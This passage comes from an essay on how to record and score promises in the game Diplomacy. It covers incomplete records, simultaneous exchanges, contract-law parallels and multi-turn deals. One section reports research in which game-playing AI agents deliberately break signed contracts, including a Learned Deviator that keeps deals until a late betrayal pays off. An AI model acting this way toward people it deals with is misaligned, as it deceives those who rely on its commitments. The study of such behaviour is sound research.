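| Italy orders it to Piedmont in S1903M, but it bounces against a French army | Not yet known | Not yet known | Kept |
| Italy orders it to hold in S1903M | Not yet known | Not yet known | Broken |
| Italy removes it in W1902A | Not yet known | Not yet known | Kept |
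| French armies dislodge it in F1902M, and Italy disbands it | Not yet known | Not yet known | Moot |
| Italy loses all its centres and units in 1902 | Not yet known | Moot | Moot |
| The game ends after W1902A | Not yet known | Open | No such phase |

The bounce is the most debatable of these cases because the army is still in Tyrolia and Austria has gained nothing. Italy still kept its promise, rather than breaking it with an excuse, because it submitted the right order and France blocked the move. The bargain already counts Austria's support as given even if Russia cuts it, so it would be inconsistent to judge Austria by its order and Italy by its result. The promise named only the spring, so Italy doesn't have to try again in the fall.

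This rule needs a safeguard because Italy can arrange a bounce. It could order its armies in Tyrolia and Venice to Piedmont, so that neither gets in, or order the army in Tyrolia to Venice while its own unit there holds. In both cases, Italy's own orders kept the army in Tyrolia, so the promise should be judged broken. A checker can usually detect an arranged bounce by looking at which power's unit blocked the move.

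If Italy removes the army in the winter, it has chosen to give up that unit rather than another, and Austria gets at least what it was promised. We can't judge whether Italy kept its promise until the spring, because Italy could still order its army in Bohemia into Tyrolia, which would break the promise.

Dislodgement raises the question of who must perform the promise. (The case needs two French armies near Tyrolia, which the original position doesn't have.) Mallya and colleagues compare a promise that the lights will be on, which anyone can fulfil by turning them on, with a promise to teach a graduate course, where it matters who does the teaching. Austria mainly wanted the Italian army gone, so the promise is like the one about the lights, and France has in effect fulfilled it by dislodging the army. But a study of whether players keep their word is about what Italy chose to do, and Italy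 never had to choose. "Moot" therefore means that nobody broke the promise and that Italy earns no credit for it. As with removal, Italy would be in breach if it ordered another unit into Tyrolia in S1903M.

Italy can be eliminated if the attack on Munich fails and other powers take its remaining centres that fall. It must then remove all its units in W1902A. Clears(11) will be true in the spring because no Italian unit can be in Tyrolia, but only because Italy has no units left to order. The verdict is therefore moot again, this time from the winter.

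For other promises, elimination makes the formula false. Suppose Italy had promised to support an Austrian attack on Warsaw by the end of 1903. Once eliminated, Italy can never do so, and a checker that follows the rule of anticipation will report "false" in W1902A. That shouldn't count as a breach, because Italy still had until the end of 1903 to give the support. The principle that "ought implies can", which Broersen takes up in his later paper, supports this conclusion. If Italy had let the deadline pass without giving the support and then lost its last centre, it would still have broken the promise.

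When Austria is the one that drops out, Italy no longer owes anyone its departure from Tyrolia, and no one is left who could release Italy from the promise. The promise therefore expires, and Italy does not break it by keeping an army in Tyrolia the following spring.

### Promises still open when the game ends

In the last row of the table, the game ends after W1902A because the players agree to a draw or reach a researcher's turn limit. Italy's promise was in force but never fell due. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because the study ended before the outcome was known. The usual example is a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends. The researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long.

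Eisner and colleagues describe three ways to judge a record that stops too soon. The weak view gives the benefit of the doubt, the strong view demands proof, and the neutral view judges what has happened so far as if the record were complete. In the earlier invented set of promises, 40 came into force, and the promisors kept 30 and broke 10. Add 10 more that were in force but still open when their games ended:

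| Treatment of the 10 open promises | Kept | Total | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak view: count them as kept | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Strong view: count them as not kept | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 30 | 40 | 75% |

The 75 per cent figure is a reasonable headline if the number of open promises appears beside it. The other two figures show how much the unseen outcomes could change it. The neutral view is less suitable here because it counts an unbroken peace as kept but an unfulfilled promise to leave as broken. A player who made many peace agreements would therefore look more honest than one who set many deadlines.

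Open-ended peace agreements need different treatment, because leaving out the open ones would leave only those that someone broke. The phases that a peace did survive are also evidence. In another invented example, ten pairs of players agree on peace with no end date:

| Movement phase of the peace | Agreements still under observation | Broken in this phase | Games that end after this phase with the peace intact |
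|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Second | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Third | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Seven of the ten agreements were never broken, but three of those seven were observed for only two phases. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the chance that a peace lasts through three phases by taking the share of agreements still under observation that survived each phase and multiplying those shares together: 8/10 × 8/8 × 4/5 = 64 per cent. Medical researchers use the same method to estimate patient survival.

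The calculation assumes that the games that stopped were otherwise like those that continued, which is often doubtful in Diplomacy. Players may agree to a draw because their alliances are holding, and a player may end a game by betraying an ally to reach 18 centres. A turn limit fixed in advance avoids this problem, but players who know about it may save their attacks for the last fall. The entry for each open promise should therefore list the last phase observed and the reason the record stopped, whether a win, a draw, a turn limit or a missing file. A promise that was to last "until the end of the game" is settled if the game reached a win or a draw, and Italy kept it if it honoured it throughout.

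## What happens when each side's move is the condition for the other's in the same turn?

In the bargain over Munich, Austria acts in the fall and Italy in the spring, so Italy can see whether its condition was met before it has to act. Players also trade favours within a single phase, and then neither can check whether the other has met its condition before acting.

Take another invented position for F1902M. England has fleets in the North Sea and Norway, and Germany has an army in the Ruhr and a fleet in Denmark. One French army holds Belgium and one Russian fleet holds Sweden, both without support. The two powers agree to help each other:

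```
England:  F North Sea supports A Ruhr - Belgium
Germany:  F Denmark supports F Norway - Sweden
```

Each attack succeeds with the promised support and bounces without it. As in the earlier examples, a power keeps its promise by submitting the right order, even if someone cuts the support.

### Three ways to write the exchange down

An annotator could record two conditional promises, each with the other's support as its antecedent:

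```
C(England, Germany, Germany orders its support, England orders its support)
C(Germany, England, England orders its support, Germany orders its support)
```

Dropping both antecedents gives two unconditional promises. The remaining choice is a joint contract, a single record that lists what every party must do and in which phase (DAIDE's AND makes a package of this kind):

```
JOINT(England, Germany)
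  F1902M  England orders its support
  F1902M  Germany orders its support
```

| England | Germany | Two conditional promises | Two unconditional promises | Joint contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Supports | Both kept | Both kept | Kept by both |
| Supports | Withholds | Germany in breach | Germany in breach | Germany in breach |
| Withholds | Supports | England in breach | England in breach | England in breach |
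| Withholds | Withholds | No breach | Both in breach | Both in breach |

If only one power gives its support, the other is in breach whichever record the annotator chose. If England alone gives support, its help is a voluntary favour under the conditional promises and a kept promise under the other two records. The records differ on breaches in the last row, where both powers withhold support. Both conditions then fail, so neither power owed anything under the conditional promises, but both are in breach under the other two records.

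The last row, where neither power performs, can have a large effect on a betrayal rate. In an invented set of 100 such exchanges, each with two promises, both powers perform in 50, one performs in 20, and neither performs in 30. If the promises are recorded as conditional, 120 of the 200 come into force and players break 20 of those, or 17 per cent. If they are recorded as unconditional, all 200 are in force and players break 80, or 40 per cent.

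The joint contract and the two unconditional promises give the same breaches in the table, but they differ before the deadline. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, gives the example of Mike and Jane, who agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. If they had exchanged unconditional promises, Mike would have been bound before Jane promised anything. Jane's promise would also still require her to feed the dog after Mike had failed to walk it. Gilbert thinks that neither result fits an everyday agreement. On her account, the two make a joint commitment, which binds nobody until both have expressed their readiness and which neither can cancel alone. It then binds both fully until one of them breaks it, which releases the other.

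Suppose England promises its support and the deadline arrives before Germany has answered. If England's promise was unconditional, England is bound; if it was an offer to make a joint contract, there is no contract yet. Or suppose Germany writes, "Don't worry about Belgium." If the two powers made separate promises, Germany has released England and still owes its own support. If they made a joint contract, Germany is proposing to call off the whole exchange, unless the two powers agree on something else. If both withhold support under a joint contract, neither breaks it first, because orders are secret and take effect together, so neither can claim that the other's breach had already released it.

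Other philosophers defend the view that an agreement is an exchange of promises. *Terms of agreement* (1995) replies to Gilbert that her examples are exchanges only in a weak sense. Sheinman, in *Agreement as Joint Promise*, argues that two promises make an agreement when they depend on each other in the right way, even if neither promise contains a condition. An annotator can leave this dispute open, because the joint contract lists the same two orders whether we call it a joint decision or a pair of linked promises.

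### Why mutual conditions give no assurance

*Two Theories of Agreement* (2007) points out that when two undertakings are conditional on each other, both parties comply if neither does anything. So if England and Germany each promise support only if the other gives it, they keep their promises whether both give support or neither does. Such promises look cautious because neither power owes anything unless the other helps, but Gilbert makes the related point that they also give neither a reason to act. England has a reason to support Germany only if it has grounds to expect Germany's support, and Germany's conditional promise doesn't provide any.

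Computer scientists treat a similar circle as a deadlock. In an example from *Formalizing and Achieving Multiparty Agreements via Commitments* (Wan and Singh, 2005), a buyer will pay if the seller ships, and the seller will ship if the buyer pays. Wan and Singh prove that neither will ever happen. If the buyer pays, the seller must have shipped earlier, and to have shipped, the seller must have been paid earlier still. The first payment would therefore require an earlier payment, which is a contradiction.

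The proof requires each condition to come true before the act it triggers. Diplomacy orders in the same phase have no such sequence, so England and Germany can both give their support and learn afterwards that both conditions were met, but the promises don't make this happen. A program that waited for its condition to come true before acting would never order the support.

In one of Wan and Singh's two solutions, a coordinator asks everyone whether they are willing to drop their conditions. If all agree, all the promises become unconditional together. If anyone refuses, none of them change. This suits orders in the same phase because it requires only that both acts happen, regardless of which comes first. Two players can do without the coordinator if they both accept the same list of orders.

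Alternatively, one party can yield and make its own promise unconditional. If England did this while Germany's promise stayed conditional, England alone would be in breach if neither made its promised move. *Two Theories of Agreement* objects to this mixture as an account of agreement because the two sides no longer depend on each other equally. The party that yields also risks a loss. Yolum and Singh (2007), in *Enacting Protocols by Commitment Concession*, imagine a customer who values some goods at $11 and counts paying for them as a loss of $10. For such a customer, paying first with no way to recover the money would be worth the risk only if the chance of delivery were above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

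In an intermediate form, the condition is the other side's promise rather than its act: "If you promise to support me into Sweden, I'll support you into Belgium." Once Germany promises, England owes its support, whatever Germany later orders. Yolum and Singh rank this form below a promise conditional on delivery, because their customer could end up owing payment without having received the goods. But their customer can wait for the goods before paying, which makes the stricter condition safe. England can't wait for Germany's order, so it loses less by accepting a promise instead. Promises can also be circular: if both powers say only "I'll promise if you promise", one of them still has to promise first, or they have to accept one text together.

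With more than two powers, conditional promises excuse more players. Suppose Italy promises to support Germany, Germany to support Austria, and Austria to support Italy, each on condition that it receives its own support. Austria supports Italy, but Italy and Germany both withhold their support. Italy received support, so it has broken its promise to Germany. Germany received none, so its promise to Austria lapsed. Austria therefore has no complaint against anyone under these promises, even though it gave support and got none. If the three had made a joint contract instead, Italy and Germany would both be in breach.

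### A player who fears defection

The choice of record also affects what a nervous player has reason to do, provided that players care about keeping their word. In this invented example, Sweden is worth 4 points to England. Using the North Sea fleet for Germany's benefit costs 1 point, because the fleet could have done something useful elsewhere. Breaking a promise costs 3 points in lost trust. Let *p* be the chance, in England's estimate, that Germany orders its support. England's secret order can't change *p*, so it expects 4*p* points from Sweden either way:

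```
Support                                               4p - 1
Withhold, with conditional promises                   4p - 3p
Withhold, with unconditional promises or a contract   4p - 3
```

With conditional promises, England breaks its word by withholding support only if Germany gives its own, so the expected penalty for withholding is 3*p* points. Supporting Germany loses England 1 point, so England does better to support only when *p* is above one third. With unconditional promises or a joint contract, withholding always loses England 3 points, so it should give its support however little it trusts Germany.

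| Chance that Germany supports | England supports | England withholds, conditional promises | England withholds, other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 1.40 | 0.60 | −0.60 |

At 25 per cent, England withholds if its promise is conditional. If Germany has the same values and the same doubts, it withholds too, and each loses the 3 points it would have gained from the completed exchange. Both withhold because they fear being cheated, although neither wanted to cheat the other.

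If breaking a promise had no consequences, England would gain 1 point by withholding, whatever Germany did and whichever record they used. The advantage of the joint contract also depends on England losing trust for its breach even when Germany has withheld as well. That may be optimistic, since Germany is in a poor position to complain and the other players may never hear of the deal. If England loses trust only when Germany has performed, the joint contract gives it no more reason to perform than conditional promises do.

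### Concurrent conditions in contract law

Contract law has long dealt with exchanges in which each side wants the other to act. Section 234 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, covers performances that are due simultaneously, such as handing over the deed to some land and paying for it on 1 July. These are called concurrent conditions. Under section 238, neither party has to perform until the other performs or offers to, with "manifested present ability to do so". Such an offer is often called a tender. Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces much of the Restatement's text on this subject.

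In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a buyer and a seller meet on 1 July to exchange a machine for $10,000. The seller doesn't offer the machine and the buyer doesn't offer the money, so neither has a claim against the other. Their promises contain no "if", but the result is the same as for two conditional promises. Trans-Lex's *Principle of simultaneous performance; right to withhold performance* (2016) has a similar rule for international commerce. By default, both sides perform at the same time, unless they agree on a different order or circumstances indicate one.

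The buyer and seller can escape their deadlock in a way that England and Germany can't, so we can't simply conclude that the two powers are not in breach when both withhold. The buyer can show the money and offer to hand it over in return for the machine. This is safe because the buyer can make the offer conditional on the seller performing at the same time. If the seller then refuses, he is in breach. In a variation on the illustration, the buyer makes this offer a day late, on 2 July, and the seller may still have to accept it.

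England can't show Germany an order in the same way. It can write that the support is ready, or even send a picture of the order, but it can change the order until the deadline. After the deadline, it is too late to carry out the exchange in F1902M. The Restatement's comments on section 234 describe a similar difficulty. When distance and poor communications prevent the parties from being assured that both are performing together, their acts are not simultaneous under the rule, even if each takes only an instant. Diplomacy orders take effect together, but because they are secret, the players lack the assurance that the rule depends on.

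(An escrow service, which Wan and Singh mention as a solution for buyers and sellers, would restore it. A game server could hold the two supports and submit them only as a pair. Ordinary Diplomacy has no such service, and adding one would remove much of the need for trust.)

A joint contract is the better default once both powers have accepted the exchange. When England writes, "I'll support you into Belgium if you support me into Sweden", and Germany answers, "Deal", the natural reading is that both will give support. Few players would think they had agreed to a deal they could both keep by doing nothing. If Germany never answers, it owes nothing, and the record should contain only England's conditional promise. Cases where both powers withheld support should have their own label, so that researchers who prefer the legal rule can count them differently.

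### When distrust proves right or wrong

Suppose England and Germany have a joint contract. England withholds its support because it expects Germany to do the same, and Germany does. Can England say it broke no promise because its distrust was justified?

Some of the Restatement text in Open Casebook seems to help England. In one illustration, a cargo owner has to pay for shipping only if the ship sails directly to Portsmouth. The ship stops at another port on the way, and the owner, unaware of the stop, refuses to pay. The refusal is not a breach because the condition failed, whether or not the owner knew. In another, a buyer rejects defective goods without noticing the defects, and the seller has no claim. On this view, a party who correctly guesses that a condition has failed is in the same position as one who knows it.

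In both illustrations, however, the other side had already failed when the refusal came, whereas Germany's failure did not come before England's. If a correct guess about Germany excuses England, then an equally correct guess about England excuses Germany, and the contract would again be satisfied by two powers that did nothing. The record should therefore show both breaches, even when the distrust proves right. England may still deserve less blame if it had evidence at the time, such as a forwarded message in which Germany promised Russia that it would leave Sweden alone. A general suspicion that Germany is unreliable is a much weaker excuse, since England could have considered that when it made the deal.

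Unlike a mere fear that the other side won't perform, an announcement that it won't can release a player from a joint contract. In a further illustration, a seller agrees to supply dressed hogs and then live ones, but says before the first delivery that the live hogs won't come. The buyer may refuse the dressed hogs too. Likewise, if Germany tells England before the deadline that it won't support the attack on Sweden, England may use its North Sea fleet for something else without breaching the joint contract. Two unconditional promises, read literally, would still oblige England to support the attack on Belgium, which is another reason not to use them for an exchange.

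Suppose that England has the same fears and withholds its support, but Germany keeps its word. England takes Sweden with German help, while the German army bounces in Belgium. England's orders don't show whether it acted out of fear or greed, but it is in breach under all three records even if its fear was sincere. The Restatement also says that a failure to perform can be a breach even if the party acted in good faith.

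England makes the same choice whether its distrust of Germany proves right or wrong. Under conditional promises, however, that choice is a breach only if the distrust was wrong, which depends on a German order England couldn't see. This is acceptable for deciding whether Germany has a complaint, but it is a poor measure of how England treats its promises. The joint contract is better for measuring that, because the same choice gets the same verdict in both cases.

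A frightened England could also have written to Germany before the deadline to call off the exchange. With conditional promises, this message would have cancelled it harmlessly. Under the joint contract, England would have needed Germany's consent to cancel, but even without that consent, the warning would have let Germany use its fleet in Denmark for something else.

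## How is a deal with several instalments written as one contract?

England and Germany exchange their supports in a single phase, but many deals run over several seasons. Suppose that in the talks before F1902M, Italy offers Austria a longer version of the Munich bargain: "Support me into Munich now, I'll move from Tyrolia to Venice in the spring, and next fall you support Munich so that Germany can't take it back." Austria answers, "Agreed." The deal has three instalments, each a dated act by one party:

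| Instalment | Phase | Who acts | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1902M | Austria | A SIL S A BOH - MUN |
| 2 | S1903M | Italy | A TYR - VEN |
| 3 | F1903M | Austria | A SIL S A MUN |

The table doesn't show how the instalments depend on each other. For example, it doesn't show whether Austria still owes the support in the fall if Italy stays in Tyrolia in the spring.

### Deals as sets of dated promises

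The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest for programs that negotiate, added a Diplomacy tournament in 2017. Its deal language, which de Jonge and colleagues (2018) describe in *The challenge of negotiation in the game of Diplomacy*, has only two building blocks. An order commitment consists of a year, a phase and an order. A demilitarised zone consists of a year, a phase, a list of powers and a list of provinces. A deal is a set of these, so the three instalments fit into one deal:

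```
{ (1902, Fall,   A SIL S A BOH - MUN),
  (1903, Spring, A TYR - VEN),
  (1903, Fall,   A SIL S A MUN) }
```

Every item has its own date, so nobody has to work out a default from the time of the message, as they do in DAIDE. Once the parties accept a deal, a program called the Notary checks that it is consistent with their earlier deals and then makes it binding. For example, the deal would conflict with an earlier one if Austria had already promised Russia a different F1903M order for the army in Silesia.

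Because deals are binding, Italy can't take Austria's support and then stay in Tyrolia. But the language has no conditions, so the deal fixes orders a year ahead even though the board may change in the meantime. If Russia cuts Austria's support in F1902M and the attack bounces, Italy must still go to Venice in the spring, and Austria must support an army that never reached Munich. If Germany takes Silesia in the spring, Austria no longer has an army there to give the support. Italy and Austria could avoid these problems by agreeing on one phase at a time, but then Austria would have to give its first support without any promise in return.

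The other gap is in the rule for demilitarised zones. Suppose Italy and Austria replace the move to Venice with a demilitarised Tyrolia in spring 1903. Informally, the named powers may neither enter a zone nor stay in it. The formal rule forbids only entering, so Italy can comply by ordering its army in Tyrolia to hold. Albert's rule for zones has the same gap. Until someone fixes the rule, Austria should insist on the order commitment, which Italy can fulfil only by ordering the move to Venice.

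The competition gives little evidence about whether long deals help. Entrants wrote only the negotiating part of a program, which ran on top of the part of an existing program, D-Brane, that chooses moves. IIIA-CSIC's *BANDANA*, a page by the Spanish institute that maintains the software, ranks four programs for 2017, with Frigate, by Ryohei Kawata and Katsuhide Fujita, in first place. The 2018 competition had no winner. According to de Jonge and colleagues, none of the negotiation algorithms submitted in those two years did significantly better than a baseline program that didn't negotiate. Frigate's first place therefore doesn't show that its deals were worth making. Kawata and Fujita won again in 2019.

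### Contracts that cover one turn

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had more success with shorter deals. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, they started with programs that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They then added a way for two players to negotiate contracts.

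A contract in their sense restricts what each side may order. If *A*ᵢ is the set of all actions open to player *i* (an action being a complete set of orders for its units), the contract is a pair:

*D* = (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ᵢ ⊆ *A*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ ⊆ *A*ⱼ

Player *i* must choose from *R*ᵢ and breaks the contract by choosing anything else. The restriction can be loose or tight. In one example, Red may not move from Ruhr to Burgundy and must move from Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move from Brest to Gascony. Both players can still order their other units freely.

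For simplicity, every contract covers only the coming turn. Italy and Austria could therefore agree on only the first instalment of their deal. They would need a new contract in the spring and another in the fall for the other two, and either power could decline to sign.

In the Mutual Proposal protocol, one of two ways of reaching a contract that Kramár and colleagues tested, each pair of players has only one possible contract, which comes into force if both propose it. In the experiments, this was a peace contract. A player breaks the peace by trying to move into a province that the other occupies, by entering or holding one of the other's supply centres, or by helping another unit to do any of this. Unlike the competition's zone rule, this definition covers an army that stays put, but only in one of the other player's supply centres. An Italian army could therefore sit in Tyrolia, which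 has no supply centre, throughout a peace with Austria.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, each player may propose one contract to each of the others, specifying every order that both sides will give. Each player then chooses one contract it has sent or received, and two players have an agreement only if they choose the same one. (They can also mark both proposals between them as acceptable, and if they rank the two differently, the program picks one at random.) A greedy proposal is likely to fail because the other player may have five better offers.

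To choose a contract, a program estimates what would follow from it. It samples the next turn many times, drawing the orders of the two parties from those that the contract allows and everyone else's orders from their usual play. A neural network then estimates each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. The program compares contracts by the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that multiplies the two sides' gains over having no deal. In an invented example, Italy has a 14 per cent chance of winning without a deal and Austria has 10 per cent:

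| Contract | Italy's chance | Austria's chance | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 11% | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| B | 17% | 13% | 3 × 3 = 9 |

The rule picks contract B, although A has the larger total, because A gives Austria almost no reason to agree.

When contracts were binding, programs that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often under Propose-Choose as programs that didn't, and up to 56 per cent more often under Mutual Proposal. Each mixture of programs played 10,000 games. Both kinds of program chose their moves by the same method, so the advantage came from the contracts. But this doesn't prove that short deals are better than long ones, because the competition's programs differed from these in many other ways.

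### When programs can break their contracts

Kramár and colleagues then let some programs break their contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and then plays as if it hadn't. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) write in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that it "forgets" them. A Conditional Deviator assumes that the other side will keep the contract and looks for the best orders against that. If Austria has agreed to order its army in Silesia to support the attack on Munich, an Italian Conditional Deviator might march on Vienna. Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

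Two kinds of defensive program reduce this advantage. A Binary Negotiator refuses to make any further contracts with a player that has broken one. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to harm the player for the rest of the game. It chooses the orders that maximise

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the chance of the player that broke the contract, and α sets how much it cares about punishment. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose one set of orders leaves Italy with a 15 per cent chance and Austria with 10, while another leaves them with 13 and 4. An ordinary program playing Italy prefers the first. A Sanctioning Agent with a grievance against Austria chooses the second, because 13 − 4 is more than 15 − 10. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

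The Learned Deviator cheats more cleverly by keeping all its contracts until its immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to be much of a threat. With its thresholds tuned for playing alone against six Sanctioning Agents, it won only 1.7 per cent more often than they did under Mutual Proposal and 1.0 per cent more often under Propose-Choose. In the games where it broke a contract, its first breach came on average at turn 82 of 101 under Mutual Proposal and turn 93 of 110 under Propose-Choose, and it won just over half of those games. It kept 99.8 and 99.7 per cent of its contracts under the two protocols respectively.

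The last two figures depend a good deal on the length of the contracts. Suppose Italy and Austria sign a one-turn peace contract on each of 81 turns, and Italy keeps the first 80 and breaks the last. Italy has kept 98.8 per cent of its contracts. If they had signed one peace contract covering all 81 turns, Italy would have made one promise and broken it. Austria loses the same centres in both cases. Anyone comparing honesty rates between studies should therefore first check how many turns a promise covers.

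One-turn contracts do have an advantage when someone cheats, because no later promises are outstanding and a program that has lost trust in its partner can refuse the next contract. But in the deal over Munich, Austria has already promised the third instalment when Italy decides whether to perform the second. The written contract has to specify what happens to Austria's promise if Italy doesn't perform.

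### Separate promises or a chain

An annotator could record three unconditional promises, with a 1 in place of each antecedent as before, or make each instalment depend on the one before it:

```
SEPARATE PROMISES
C(Austria, Italy, 1, instalment 1)
C(Italy, Austria, 1, instalment 2)
C(Austria, Italy, 1, instalment 3)

CHAIN
C(Austria, Italy, 1, instalment 1)
C(Italy, Austria, instalment 1 performed, instalment 2)
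C(Austria, Italy, instalment 2 performed, instalment 3)
```

Suppose Austria gives its support in F1902M and Italy takes Munich. In S1903M Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to hold. Austria sees this and uses its army in Silesia for something else in F1903M. Germany then retakes Munich.

| Phase | What happens | Separate promises | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1902M | Austria gives its support | Austria kept its promise | Austria kept its promise |
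| S1903M | Italy holds in Tyrolia | Italy in breach | Italy in breach |
| F1903M | Austria doesn't support Munich | Austria in breach | Lapsed, so Austria owed nothing |

The two records differ only in the last phase. Under the separate promises, Austria is as guilty as Italy, although it only stopped helping a partner that had cheated it. If Austria supports Munich in F1903M anyway, the separate promises count this as keeping a promise, while the single contract counts it as a favour to Italy.

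The difference is larger if the deal fails earlier. If Austria holds in F1902M and neither power does anything more for the other, the separate promises produce three breaches, two by Austria and one by Italy, while the chain produces only one, by Austria. In an invented set of 100 such deals, the parties complete 70, and 10 fail at each of the three instalments, after which nobody performs anything.

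| Way of counting | Breaches | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate promises | 60 | 300 promises | 20% |
| Chain | 30 | 270 promises in force | 11% |
| Whole deals | 30 | 100 deals | 30% |

The chain gives the lowest breach rate because it counts only one breach for each failed deal but still counts every performed instalment. The chain better records who wronged whom, while the share of whole deals is more useful to a player who wants to know how often such deals are completed.

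A chain is also easily broken by accident. If each instalment has a 5 per cent chance of being missed by accident, perhaps through an invalid order, a deal with three instalments is completed 86 per cent of the time and one with ten only 60 per cent. After a slip, Austria can continue the deal by telling Italy that it will give the fall support anyway. Austria then owes the support because of this new promise.

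### What each instalment should depend on

The three instalments can form a joint contract, like the one for England and Germany, with one more column for what each instalment depends on:

```
JOINT(Austria, Italy)
  1  F1902M  Austria  A SIL S A BOH - MUN  owed from the start
  2  S1903M  Italy    A TYR - VEN          owed if Austria performed 1
  3  F1903M  Austria  A SIL S A MUN        owed if Italy performed 2
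```

Each instalment should depend on what the other party last had to do, so the column shouldn't automatically point to the previous line. If the parties add a fourth instalment, in which Austria keeps its units out of Tyrolia in S1904M, that instalment should depend on Italy's departure in S1903M. If it depended on the third instalment, Austria could free itself of the fourth by withholding its support in F1903M. With the fourth tied to Italy's departure, once Italy has left, Austria breaks two promises if it withholds that support and then enters Tyrolia.

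For the same reason, the contract shouldn't make an instalment depend on everything before it. Suppose Austria refuses the first support, but Italy gets into Munich without it and leaves Tyrolia anyway. Under the record above, Austria still owes the fall support. If that third instalment required both earlier ones, Austria's own refusal would release it from the obligation.

A release can also cancel a later instalment by accident. In the winter, Austria tells Italy that it may keep its army in Tyrolia after all, because the army is useful against Germany. Italy stays, so it hasn't performed the second instalment, and on a literal reading the third instalment, Austria's promise of support, lapses. "Performed" in the last column should therefore mean "performed, or released by the other party". If Austria wants to be released from its own promise in exchange, it has to say so, and Italy has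 to agree to the change.

### Dependent covenants

English courts had to choose between the same two records. In *Nichols v Raynbred* (1615), Nichols promised Raynbred a cow, and Raynbred promised fifty shillings for it. The court held that Nichols could sue for the money without showing that he had delivered the cow, because each had given a promise in return for a promise. The two promises, or covenants, were independent, so Raynbred could bring his own action if the cow never came.

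*Kingston v Preston* (1773) is the classic case on the other side. Preston, a silk merchant, agreed to employ Kingston for a year and a quarter and then transfer his business to Kingston and another man, who would pay for the stock in monthly instalments. Kingston was to give good security for the payments before the transfer. He gave none, Preston kept the business, and Kingston sued. His lawyers argued that the covenants were independent, so Preston had to hand over the business and could sue separately for the missing security.

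Lord Mansfield rejected this. Preston had bargained for security to avoid relying on Kingston's personal promise to pay, and the argument would have left him with only that promise. Mansfield distinguished independent covenants from dependent ones, where one party need not perform until the other has performed an earlier act. (He also recognised covenants that both sides perform at the same time, like the exchange between England and Germany.) The parties' evident meaning and the order in which their bargain requires the acts determine whether a covenant is independent or dependent, even if the clauses are written in a different order.

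That rule suits the deal over Munich. Italy and Austria never used the word "if", but each act is partly in return for the one before it, and the dates show the order. An annotator should therefore read a sequence of alternating favours as a chain, unless the messages show otherwise. For example, if Italy had written "I'll go to Venice in the spring whatever you decide about Munich", its departure would be independent.

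The case for the chain is stronger in Diplomacy than in law. Independent covenants are tolerable when each side can sue, as Raynbred could hope to recover the value of the cow he was promised. Austria has no court to turn to, so if it had to support Munich after Italy had broken its promise, it would lose what Italy had promised, give its own support as well, and recover nothing.

### Partial and late performance

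Suppose the contract requires Italy to order its army to Venice in S1903M, but Italy orders it to Piedmont. Austria wanted the army away from Vienna and Trieste, and Piedmont is farther from both than Venice is. A strict chain would still free Austria from supporting Munich, because Italy did not give the order in the contract.

The Restatement of Contracts avoids such results by releasing the other party only if the failure is material. One test of this is how much of its expected benefit the other party loses. Austria has lost nothing by this test, so it still owes the fall support. If the army had gone to Trieste instead, Austria would have lost the whole benefit and would owe nothing.

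A record can handle this with two tests for each instalment:

| Test for instalment 2 | What Italy must do | What the test decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Order A TYR - VEN | Whether Italy kept its promise |
| Essential | Order the army out of Tyrolia and not into Austrian territory | Whether Austria still owes instalment 3 |

Italy's move to Piedmont fails the exact test but passes the essential one, so the annotator records a small breach by Italy, and Austria still owes the support. The annotator should write the essential test before looking at the orders, as with the test for an antecedent.

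Some deals also contain several bargains. Italy and Austria might add that Italy's fleet will support Austria into Greece in S1903M, and that Austria will support the same fleet into the Aegean Sea that fall. The Restatement allows a contract to be divided into pairs of acts if each act in a pair is a fair return for the other. If Italy helps in Greece but stays in Tyrolia, Austria then owes the support into the Aegean but not the support of Munich. The dependence column can show this because the Aegean support depends only on the help in Greece.

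Late performance is harder to handle. If Italy stays through the spring and orders its army to Venice in F1903M, Austria must write its orders for Munich before it sees the move. The third instalment has already lapsed, and leaving late doesn't restore it. Italy can propose in the talks before F1903M that both now perform, but that is a new exchange within one phase, with the risks such exchanges bring.

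### "I owe you one"

Players often leave the last instalment open. Austria might accept Italy's "Help me into Munich and I owe you one" instead of naming a support for the following fall. DAIDE's XOY expresses this kind of debt, but the orders alone can't show whether Italy has returned the favour.

An annotator can still follow the debt by recording three events:

| Event | Example | What Italy owes afterwards |
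|---|---|---|
| The debt arises | Austria supports the attack on Munich in F1902M | One favour of similar value, with no date |
| Austria calls it in | Before F1903M, Austria asks the Italian army in Venice to support Trieste | An answer |
| Italy agrees to the request | "Fine, then we're even" | A VEN S A TRI in F1903M |

Only the last event creates a promise that a checker can test. If Italy agrees and then orders something else, it breaks that promise in F1903M.

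If Italy refuses because it needs the army against France, the debt remains open. One refusal proves little, since Italy promised a favour, not any favour Austria might choose. Italy can also refuse an excessive request without bad faith, such as giving up Venice in return for one support. But if Italy refuses several modest requests, and the orders show that its units were free to help, an annotator has reason to mark the debt as dishonoured. Because this judgement depends on a pattern, the record should list the requests and refusals.

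A debt that Austria never calls in is still open when the game ends. Neither that debt nor one that Austria forgives should count as a broken promise.

### Whether the next instalment gives a reason to perform

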